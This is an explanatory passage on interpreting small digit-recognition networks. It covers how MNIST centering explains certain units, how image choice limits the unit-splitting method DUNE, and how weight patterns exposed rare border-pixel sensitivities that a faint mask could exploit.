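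In the pruned digit network, two "not-a-1" units fire for ink near the bottom edge, which helps distinguish a 7 from a 1. The reason low ink counts against a 1 is hard to see from the weights. Each MNIST image is centered on the digit's center of mass, and a 7 has most of its ink near the top, so its foot ends up lower than that of a 1. If the digits were centered differently, the same weights might be useless.

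Methods that split units also depend on images. Bağcı and colleagues note that the choice of images determines which concepts *DUNE* can extract. If a unit responds to cats and cars but the collection contains no cars, splitting the unit can't produce a car subunit.

Weights can also reveal responses that are hard to detect from a dataset. When Pearce and colleagues trained a digit network without adding noise to the images, its strongest patterns included isolated pixels near the border that contain ink in less than 1 percent of images. Average activations over the dataset would hardly show this dependence. They used the patterns to design a faint mask covering only those border pixels, and adding it to ordinary digits made the network misclassify many of them.
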